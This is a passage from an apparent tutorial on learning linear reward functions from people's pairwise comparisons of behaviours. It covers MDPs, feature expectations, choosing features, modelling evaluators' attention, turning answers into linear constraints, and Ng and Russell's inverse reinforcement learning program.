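# Learning a reward function by asking which of two behaviours is better

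## The problem and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Somebody has to write that rule. This is easy enough for chess, where a win can earn one point and any other result nothing, but it is hard for most of what people would like a machine to do.

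Learning the reward function from comparisons is one way around the difficulty. The learner, a program that does not know the reward function, shows a person pairs of behaviours, asks which behaviour in each pair is better, and infers which reward functions could have produced the answers. In the simplest form of the method, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities the designer already knows how to measure, and only the weights are unknown. The method needs a model or simulator of the environment, the list of features, and someone to answer the questions. It produces the weights that agree with every answer, and a way of acting that does best under such weights.

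Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver trades off, including a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact number for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could supply those numbers with any confidence. The goal may be easy to state in English (they suggest the driver's "personal happiness") but very hard to write as a function of where the cars are. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) reduce a car trip to time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort, but the same problem remains. Few people could say how many dollars a smoother ride is worth, but many could look at two trips and pick one.

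In practice engineers tend to adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested how well that works. They asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to weight eight features of a simulated moon landing so as to match a domain expert's preferences, which were shown in 15 pairs of video clips. Five of them could see only the total reward their weights gave each clip. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results landed on the pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's comparisons, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the comparisons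 seem to have held information that people struggled to extract unaided, and even the group with the score needed 44 changes. An algorithm can adjust the weights instead, once the task has a mathematical form.

### States, actions and a linear reward

The problem is usually written as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. It also has a probability for each starting state, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1), and a reward function. For a robot that carries parcels through an office building, a state might record which room the robot is in and whether it still has the parcel. An action moves it to a neighbouring room, but the move sometimes fails because a door sticks. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If something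 from the robot's history also matters, such as how far the battery has run down, the designer has to include it in the state.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. One run of a policy is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

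With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of the same reward now. Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight and keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. The value of a policy is its return averaged over the starting states, the sticking doors and any randomness in the policy.

A linear reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), where φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s and w is the list of weights. The designer knows φ but not the true weights, w*. Doubling every weight doubles the value of every policy but does not change their ranking, so only the proportions between the weights matter.

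A linear reward can still capture nonlinear effects, because its features can be anything. A designer who thinks discomfort grows with the square of acceleration can make squared acceleration a feature. Shi and Knox give this flexibility as one reason to accept a linear reward. They add that people can read such a reward, and that their own geometric method makes sense only in a linear setting.

Some preferences, though, can't be fitted by any choice of features. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who judges a robot on position, speed and stability, and always prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose option X scores 3, 2 and 1 on those features, Y scores 1, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 1 and 3. Then Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. No reward function,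 linear or not, can reproduce this cycle, because it gives each option a single number. A majority vote among several people can also produce a cycle, even when each person's preferences are consistent. The method assumes that the answers come, at least roughly, from a person whose preferences don't form a cycle.

### Feature expectations

With a linear reward, the value of a policy splits into one part that depends on the weights and another that depends on the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng derive this in a few lines:

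V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)]

= E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

= w·μ(π)

E is the average over runs of the policy, and Σ is the sum over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the average and the sum, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step of every run. The remaining average is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, which give the average discounted total of each feature over a run.

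Suppose the parcel robot's first feature is 1 when it is in a crowded corridor and 0 otherwise. On a three-step trip by the short route, the feature is 1, then 0, then 1, so its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81. The second feature is 1 at the step when the parcel arrives and 0 at all others. The parcel arrives on the third step, so this feature's total is 0.81. If every run goes this way, the short route has μ = (1.81, 0.81). A detour through the basement avoids crowded corridors but delivers only on the fifth step, so its μ is (0, 0.9⁴), or about (0, 0.66).

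The better route depends on the weights. If delivery has a weight of 1 and crowded corridors have a weight of −0.05, the short route is worth 0.72 and the detour 0.66. If the corridor weight is −0.10 instead, the short route is worth only 0.63, so the detour is better. A person who picks the detour therefore gives the learner information about the weights without having to name one.

Real runs vary, so μ is an average over runs. If the second corridor is crowded only half the time, the first total is 1.81 on half of the runs and 1 on the rest, so its average is 1.405. In larger problems, the learner estimates μ by running the policy many times in a simulator and averaging the totals. It has to cut endless runs short, but the discount keeps the error small. With γ = 0.9 and features between 0 and 1, no feature total can exceed 10, and stopping after 44 steps changes it by less than 0.1.

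The vector μ reduces a policy, which may be very complicated, to k numbers. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ policies that pick one fixed action in each state, more than a million of them. Under a linear reward, any two policies with the same μ are equally good whatever the weights are, however different they look to somebody watching.

### Mixing policies and counting visits

If the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip, taking the short route on heads and the detour on tails, its feature expectations are halfway between those of the two routes, at about (0.905, 0.73). In general, a robot that follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise has feature expectations λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). This requires a single toss at the start of each trip. A robot that tossed again at every step would wander between the routes, and its feature expectations need not be near the average of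 the two.

On a graph with one axis per feature, each policy is a point, and mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them. Mixtures of all the policies fill a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and corners. For any fixed weights, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, so a mixture is never better than the best of them. Mixtures are useful for matching feature totals that a learner has observed in someone else's behaviour, because these totals can fall between the points for the learner's own policies.

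Suppose every pair of a state and an action has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and takes that action, and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations are then the expected discounted number of visits to each pair. These visit counts, x(s, a), are called the occupancy measure of the policy, and the value of the policy is the sum of R(s, a)·x(s, a) over all pairs. (The derivation above still holds when the reward depends on the action as well as the state.) Every reward function is linear in these features. The drawback, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, is that the learner starts with essentially no idea which policies are better than others. It would have to find a separate weight for every state-action pair, whereas a driving task might need only a dozen weights with other features.

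Even when nobody uses them as features, visit counts are useful, because simple equations describe exactly which counts are possible. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted visits that flow in from other states:

Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here α(s) is the starting probability, P(s | s′, a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, and the second sum runs over all pairs of s′ and a′. Syed and colleagues show that any non-negative numbers satisfying these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. (In a state with no visits, any action will do.) Applying this to the average of the visit counts for the short route and the detour gives the robot an ordinary rule for each room with the same value as the mixture,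 so it doesn't need the coin.

### Linear programs

A linear program is a problem of choosing numbers, the variables, to make a weighted sum of them, the objective, as large or as small as possible. The choice must satisfy constraints, each of which requires another weighted sum of the variables to be at most, at least or exactly a given amount. For instance, we might maximise 2x + y, where x and y are not negative, x ≤ 3 and x + y ≤ 4. The permitted points form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), where the objective is 0, 6, 7 and 4, so the answer is (3, 1). If some point satisfies the constraints and the objective cannot improve without limit, the best point can always be a corner. This is because the objective rises steadily in one direction, so we can move until we reach an edge and then follow the edge to a corner. If the objective is level along an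 edge, all its points tie, including the corners. Standard software solves programs with many thousands of variables.

Finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear program. The variables are the visit counts, the constraints are the flow equations, and the objective is total reward. The corners of the feasible region correspond to the policies with one fixed action per state. For the MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, we can therefore solve a program with 40 variables and 10 equations instead of searching through about a million policies.

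The expression w·μ is linear in either the weights w or the feature expectations μ when the other is fixed. Learning from comparisons fixes the policies instead of the weights, so the learner can treat the feature expectations of the two behaviours as known numbers and the weights as the variables. Each answer from the person then becomes a linear constraint on the weights.

### Judging and performing

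Two kinds of people can help a learner that does not know the reward. An expert follows a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, under the true reward. When the learner watches that behaviour, the expert is also a demonstrator. An evaluator only says which of two behaviours is better, and need not be able to perform the task.

da Silva, Costa and Lima, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, a paper from 2006, built their method around an evaluator who does not know the best policy and cannot write down the reward, but can choose between two behaviours. They asserted that comparing is easier than defining the task, and did not test it on people; the evaluator in their experiments was a formula with weights that they had picked themselves. Better evidence came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used paid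 contractors with no special training. The contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over a typical answer. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which would be awkward to demonstrate with a body that is nothing like a human one. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores, though only in some domains.

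An expert's demonstration can give the learner much more information than an evaluator's answer, which compares only one pair of behaviours. If the demonstrated policy is optimal, it is at least as good as every other policy, so one demonstration can replace a great many comparisons. But this holds only if the expert is as good as the learner assumes, and for many tasks no expert is available.

The method combines two separate lines of work, inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and used a linear program to choose among them. Abbeel and Ng added feature expectations and an algorithm for imitating the expert. Preference elicitation comes from decision theory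 and infers what people value from their answers to questions. An analyst might ask a patient to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or a worse one, and infer from the choices how much the patient values each outcome. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, noted that people find such questions hard and often answer inconsistently, and proposed to stop asking once the decision was good enough. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, turned the answers into linear constraints on the unknown utilities. Outcome probabilities play the same role in these constraints as feature expectations do in an MDP. Da Silva, Costa and Lima combined the two approaches, taking the linear reward and the MDP from inverse reinforcement learning and the questions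 from preference elicitation. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, gave a single linear program that lets a learner use both an expert's recorded behaviour and an evaluator's comparisons.

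## Choosing the features and what the evaluator is shown

The learner can only find weights for features that are on its list. The parcel robot's list contains delivery and crowded corridors, but suppose the evaluator also dislikes hearing the robot rattle past a meeting. This evaluator gives delivery a weight of 1, passing through a crowded corridor −0.05, and passing a meeting −0.04. When nobody is meeting, the short route beats the basement detour by 0.72 to 0.66. When there is a meeting beside both crowded corridors, the short route is worth 0.647 and the detour 0.656, so the evaluator picks the detour.

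Both answers are honest, but each route has the same totals for the robot's two features on both days. With the delivery weight fixed at 1, the answer on the quiet day requires a corridor weight of at least −0.085, and the answer on the meeting day requires at most −0.085. Only −0.085 satisfies both, and it scores the two routes equally, even though the evaluator preferred one of them on each day.

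A designer can at least notice a contradiction, but a missing feature doesn't always produce one. If the learner only asks its questions on mornings when every crowded corridor has a meeting beside it, the evaluator picks the detour every time, and a corridor weight of −0.09 explains all the answers. In the evening, the corridors are crowded with people going home and there are no meetings, so the evaluator would prefer the short route. The robot still goes through the basement because the learner has put the missing feature's weight on a feature that happened to vary with it.

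Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated comparisons from a known reward, trained a neural network to predict them, and then trained the robot on the network's reward. When the network's input included everything the true reward depended on, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When they removed information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. The learned reward put too much weight on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and some on a joint angle unrelated to feeding, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same information removed succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed to infer the reward but not to feed the patient.

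Adding every available measurement can make the learned reward worse. In a reaching task, the network also received joint velocities, which had no effect on the true reward. After training on more than 52,000 comparisons, it predicted 96.6% of new ones correctly, yet the arm spun very fast and reached the target only 10% of the time, because speed and reward had been slightly correlated in the training data. Removing the irrelevant features helped a great deal. The form of a feature also matters: a robot that was supposed to scratch an itch did much better once Tien and colleagues supplied a ready-made feature for "scratched", although the network already had the raw measurements needed to work it out. A linear reward with a dozen features can go wrong in fewer ways than a neural network, but it can make the same mistake with correlated features.

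Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't reveal the problem either. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such methods estimate which candidate objective might be right but don't check whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot also measure how well its candidates explain what the person does.

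### Deriving the list

It is easy to forget a feature when no training case reveals that it is missing. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopper who adjusts a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the program has not wrongly picked one. When given new flights, the program books a cheap overnight one. Asking her to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one would have exposed the mistake, but only if overnight travel was on the list of features.

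Shi and Knox propose a procedure for writing the list. The designer writes down everything the task should achieve, asks why each item matters, and repeats this until only fundamental objectives are left. For a car trip, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, while avoiding tolls reduces cost. Each fundamental objective then needs at least one outcome variable that the designer can measure. Their examples include trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, peak acceleration or jerk as a stand-in for collisions, and a satisfaction score for passenger discomfort.

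This list is usually longer than it needs to be, because some variables cause others. The designer therefore draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, gives every variable a weight for the burden of measuring it, and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that covers the variables that matter. A variable is covered if it is in the set, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose duration and jerk are the only causes of passenger satisfaction, and the weights are 1 for duration, 2 for jerk and 10 for satisfaction. Choosing duration and jerk covers all three variables with a total weight of 3, compared with 13 for choosing all three. Shi and Knox prove that a set covers the variables that matter exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to any of them. Finding the lowest-weight set is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard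 algorithms solve quickly even on large graphs.

The procedure assumes that every objective has a measurable stand-in and that somebody knows the causal links. Someone also has to decide how to break causal loops. For example, trip time and collisions affect each other, and Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from time to collisions because time is measurable first. They also assume a linear reward, which can cause problems when variables are left out. If passengers tolerate jolts on a short trip but hate them on a long one, satisfaction depends on the product of jerk and duration. No weighted sum of the two can reproduce that, so the product would have to be a feature too. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unknown whether people who follow the procedure forget fewer features than people who just write a list.

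### Getting features from the evaluator

Earlier researchers tried to take some of this work off the designer. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) added one learned feature to four hand-written driving features, which covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The learned feature was the output of a small neural network trained on each person's comparisons. Fifteen drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation, then 75 more as a test. The extra feature improved the test predictions by 2% to 21% for every driver except one, whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. It also produced different driving styles for different people, whereas the hand-written features alone had produced nearly the same trajectory for almost everybody.

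For one driver, the learned feature could not distinguish being ahead of another car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two. Katz and colleagues had to add another input to fix this. So even when the features are learned, the designer still has to choose the network's inputs.

Another approach is to ask the evaluator for a reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. In their model, the probability that the evaluator names feature f is proportional to exp(β w_f |Δ_f|), where Δ_f is the difference between the two trajectories' totals for that feature and β is higher for more reliable answers. If the answers are perfectly reliable and the designer has defined the features so that all the weights are positive,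 naming f means that

w_f |Δ_f| ≥ w_i |Δ_i| for every other feature i.

Each of these is a linear inequality on the weights. With the seven driving features that Basu and colleagues used, one answer gives six inequalities in addition to the one from the comparison.

Ten people answered 20 questions that asked for a reason and 20 that did not. They then compared the resulting driving in new situations and chose the version learned with reasons 74% of the time. In a pilot, people's comparisons were also more consistent when they came with a feature question, perhaps because the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features. The method needs features that a person can understand, which a neural network's output may not be. It also cannot uncover a missing feature, because the evaluator picks from the learner's own list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*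 (2026) addresses missing features by having a person edit the robot's surroundings to teach it. In one test case, the robot must avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup.

### Policies, trajectories and invented outcomes

The designer also has to decide what the evaluator compares. Da Silva and colleagues used whole policies, and showed the evaluator only their feature expectations. For their simulated rescue robots, these were three discounted averages, for walking, crossing doors and using stairs. Their evaluator was a formula, so it could easily compare these numbers, but a person would have to judge quantities like 1.405 crowded corridors, which no single run produces.

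An evaluator who sees only these numbers can't react to anything outside the list, so a missing feature causes no contradictions in the answers and nobody notices it. In a footnote, Da Silva and colleagues mention the more general case of an evaluator who watches the behaviour and measures it separately. This makes learning harder, but it makes it possible to tell from the answers that a feature is missing.

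The learner usually has only an estimate of the feature expectations, the average over m simulated runs, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate:

μ̂(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of run i. The typical error for each feature is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of that feature's total across runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The short route's corridor total is 1.81 on half of the runs and 1 on the rest, which makes σ about 0.4, so 100 runs give an error of about 0.04.

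The error doesn't make the constraint wrong if the evaluator judged the estimates themselves, because the answer is true of those numbers, but it can if the evaluator judged the actual routes. For example, the true corridor weight might be −0.108, and an evaluator who knows both routes well might correctly prefer the short one. From the exact average of 1.405, the learner would conclude that the weight is at least −0.110. If its estimate of the average were 0.04 too high, it would conclude that the weight is at least −0.107, which rules out the true value.

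Two single trajectories are easier to judge because a person can watch them. They also avoid sampling error, since the learner counts the features of the exact runs it showed. But the answer applies only to those runs. With a corridor weight of −0.12, a lucky run of the short route, in which the second corridor happens to be empty, is worth 0.69. The evaluator prefers it to the detour, which is worth 0.66. But the short route is worth only 0.64 on average, so the detour is the better policy. A learner that uses the run's totals correctly concludes that the corridor weight is at least −0.15, while one that uses the policy's average wrongly concludes that it is at least −0.11.

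Recorded runs can occur in the environment, but trajectories that a program has computed to use as questions may look very odd. Katz and colleagues show a question, generated purely to be informative, in which the car crashes repeatedly into another car in one trajectory and drives off the road and reverses in the other. They replaced such pairs with trajectories that were each optimal for some plausible set of weights. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses an adjustable penalty on unlikely trajectories. Without the penalty, the trajectories can be incomprehensible to the user and unlike anything the robot will meet, but a large penalty may make them too ordinary to be informative.

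Comparing real policies has the opposite limitation, because it covers only trade-offs the robot can face. One of da Silva and colleagues' robots could neither open doors nor climb stairs, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the weights for doors and stairs from comparisons between its policies. A learner can avoid this limitation by inventing two lists of feature totals and asking which is better. Shi and Knox, who take this approach, liken it to asking "would you rather": a 20-minute trip for $15, say, or a 30-minute trip for $9. The totals are exact, and the learner can test any trade-off. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved that a learner that chooses its own pairs can efficiently recover the weights to a good approximation. For many distributions, a learner given randomly drawn pairs can't do this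 without strong extra assumptions, even if every answer is correct, though it can still learn to predict the answers.

The drawback is that invented outcomes may be impossible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested the idea on simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Language models proposed the features and guessed a range for each total. The program then drew totals at random from those ranges and asked about pairs that differed in at most two features. With answers computed from a known reward, the method generally ranked real trajectories at least as well as methods that had learned from comparisons of real ones. The test doesn't isolate the effect of using invented pairs, because the program chose those pairs to be informative but drew the real ones at random, and the rival methods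 used neural networks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tried the method with human evaluators, and they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about impossible outcomes. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving them towards familiar values. That also seems wise because, if someone's preferences are only roughly linear, their answers about extreme outcomes may be a poor guide to their preferences about ordinary ones.

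### Evaluators who attend to only some features

So far we have assumed that the evaluator weighs every feature that matters. Mindermann and colleagues note that this gets harder as the options differ in more ways, with some differences favouring one option and some the other. A busy evaluator may look at only one feature. Someone who notices the crowds but ignores the delivery times will always pick the detour for the parcel robot, and the learner will infer that the corridor weight is below −0.085 even if it is really −0.05.

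Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built attention into the learner's model of the evaluator. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the evaluator prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B))), and gave each feature l an attention level βₗ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σₗ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))))

Here φₗ(A) is the total of feature l on trajectory A. If βₗ is zero, the feature does not affect the evaluator's answers.

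Their robot begins with demonstrations and uses comparisons to fill in what the demonstrators neglected. A few months earlier, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) had shown how to find those gaps. If a person is careful to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the distance between them varies little from one demonstration to the next. If it varies a lot, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

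The October method keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and starts with weights near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. The robot is then uncertain mostly about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those. The robot can also tell the evaluator which feature to focus on.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, this starting point beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest and averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features. Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, who each tried the old and new starting points, both with and without the instruction to focus. They did two tasks of ten questions for each of the four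 combinations. The new starting point and the instruction both improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Participants found the questions easier with the instruction and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without it. But they did not significantly prefer having the instruction, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

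Real use would be harder, because the researchers told the participants what the robot's goal should be, simulated the demonstrations, and gave the method the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore tested whether people could apply a goal they were given, not whether they could express their own.

Narrow attention also has a drawback. In the simulations with one neglected feature, focused questions helped at first, but the results then got worse. If an evaluator looks only at the cup's distance from a person, even a perfectly reliable answer reveals only the sign of that weight. It doesn't show how much extra distance from the person would justify passing closer to the laptop, because the evaluator must consider both distances to judge that. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the evaluator's attention as the neglected feature becomes clearer, but they have not yet tested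 when to do it or by how much.

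## Turning answers into constraints and solving for the weights

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot settles on three features, speed, quiet and battery, and measures each so that more is better. The robot has four policies to choose from, with these feature expectations:

| Policy | Speed | Quiet | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 |

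The evaluator's true weights are w* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so A is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.4, B is worth 4.9, C 4.8 and D 5.5. The learner has asked three questions, and the evaluator preferred A to B, B to C and D to A.

### From one answer to a half-space

If the evaluator prefers A to B, then A is worth at least as much as B:

w·μ(A) ≥ w·μ(B)

w·(μ(A) − μ(B)) ≥ 0

The difference vector μ(A) − μ(B) is (8 − 5, 2 − 6, 4 − 3) = (3, −4, 1), so the answer tells the learner that

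3w₁ − 4w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0.

Policy A is better than policy B by three units of speed and one of battery, and B is better than A by four units of quiet. The evaluator judged A's advantages to be worth at least as much as B's.

On a graph with one axis per weight, the weights that make the left side zero form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the difference vector. The answer rules out everything on one side of that plane and leaves the half-space where the angle between w and the difference vector is at most 90 degrees. If the evaluator had preferred B, the learner would have kept the other side.

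Other kinds of answer also fit this form. Da Silva and colleagues let the evaluator call two policies equally good, which turns the inequality into an equation and confines the weights to the plane. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes evaluators who also indicate how strongly they prefer one path to the other. An answer at the end of the scale gives a tighter half-space than a plain choice would, and any answer short of the end gives an equation.

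### From several answers to a cone

The difference vectors for B over C and D over A are (2, 1, −6) and (−2, 3, 1), so the weights must satisfy three inequalities:

3w₁ − 4w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0

2w₁ + w₂ − 6w₃ ≥ 0

−2w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0

If a weight vector satisfies all three constraints, so does any positive multiple of it. If two weight vectors satisfy them, so does their sum, because adding two non-negative numbers gives a non-negative number. A set with these properties is a convex cone. Here the cone looks like a three-sided pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base.

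Each edge of the pyramid is a direction in which two of the inequalities become equations. Solving them in pairs gives (19, 10, 8), (23, 20, 11) and (7, 5, −1). The last of these has a negative battery weight, which the designer has ruled out by assuming that more battery is never worse. Cutting the cone where the battery weight reaches zero replaces that edge with two others, (3, 2, 0) and (4, 3, 0). If we scale every vector so that its weights sum to 1, the consistent weights form a flat figure with four corners:

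(0.514, 0.270, 0.216), (0.426, 0.370, 0.204), (0.571, 0.429, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0).

The true weights lie inside it. A further answer would either slice a piece off this figure or leave it unchanged.

### The zero solution and the size of the weights

The tip of the cone, w = 0, satisfies every answer an evaluator could give, because each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. But it gives every policy a value of zero, so the robot can't use it to choose between policies. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, since any constant reward, including zero, makes any expert's policy optimal. Parr (2024) points out in *Learning From Observing Behavior* that a linear program with only the optimality constraints and no objective could therefore return a reward of zero.

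Strict inequalities would exclude zero, but linear programs can't use them. If the permitted region doesn't include its boundary, it may have no best point, because the objective can keep improving as points get closer to the boundary.

Only the proportions between the weights matter, so Shi and Knox treat the weights as a point on a sphere of radius 1. With three features, the learner then has only two numbers to find. Fixing the overall size of the weights is called normalisation, and there are three common ways to do it.

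Da Silva and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes all-zero weights, keeps the problem linear, and lets people read the weights as shares. But the designer must know whether more of each feature is good or bad. For the rescue robots, more of every feature was bad, so da Silva and colleagues reversed the signs. If a designer gets a sign wrong, the best the program can do is give that feature a weight of zero. Requiring only that the weights sum to 1 doesn't solve this. The weights (3, −1, −2) sum to 0, so no scaling makes them sum to 1. Rescaling (1, −2, 0) to sum to 1 gives (−1, 2, 0), which reverses every preference.

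A box, such as −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature, allows weights of either sign and is also linear. It limits how large the weights can get but still lets them all be zero, so the program needs an objective that pushes them away from zero. Shi and Knox start with a box from 0 to 1 and rescale the result afterwards. They offer the larger box as an alternative when some weights may be negative.

The last option is to fix the Euclidean length, √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), at 1. This treats all directions alike, whereas the box from −1 to 1 lets a vector reach a length of 1.73 towards a corner but only 1 along an axis. But the limit is curved, so linear programming can no longer solve the problem.

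### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, faced the problem of zero with a different kind of evidence. In the simplest version of their method, the learner knows what the expert does in every state, and the reward is a list R with one number per state. Relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The value of following the expert, listed for every starting state, satisfies

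V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix and the inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it helps. In other words, taking another action once and then going back to the expert's policy must never be better. Writing P₁(i) for the row of P₁ that belongs to state i, this means P₁(i)V ≥ Pₐ(i)V. Substituting for V gives one constraint for each state i and each other action a:

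(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The part in front of R is a list of known numbers, which *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) calls Fₐᵢ. Each constraint therefore defines a half-space, just as an evaluator's answer does. γFₐᵢ is the difference in expected visits between two behaviours that start in state i, one that follows the expert throughout and one that takes action a first and then follows the expert. Because we assume the expert is optimal, the first behaviour must be at least as good as the second. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions needs only 30 such constraints.

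Many rewards satisfy these constraints, so Ng and Russell added an objective. The full program is:

maximise Σᵢ minₐ (Fₐᵢ·R) − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

subject to Fₐᵢ·R ≥ 0 for every state i and every action a other than 1,

and −R_max ≤ Rᵢ ≤ R_max for every state i.

The first sum adds up, over all states, how much better the expert's action is than the next best one. This favours rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the alternatives. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises large rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. Without the limit R_max, doubling a reward with a positive objective would double the objective, so the objective would have no maximum.

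The standard way to express the minimum and the absolute values linearly is to add variables and constraints. For each state, we introduce a variable sᵢ, require sᵢ ≤ Fₐᵢ·R for every a, and maximise the sum of the sᵢ. At the maximum, each sᵢ equals the smallest gap. For the penalty, we introduce uᵢ with uᵢ ≥ Rᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −Rᵢ, and subtract λ times the sum of the uᵢ from the objective.

A building with three rooms in a row shows the effect of the penalty. The robot can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The expert always moves right, and γ is 0.9. Then V₃ = 10R₃, V₂ = R₂ + 9R₃ and V₁ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃. The three gaps between moving right and moving left are

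V₂ − V₁ = −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃

V₃ − V₁ = −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃

V₃ − V₂ = −R₂ + R₃

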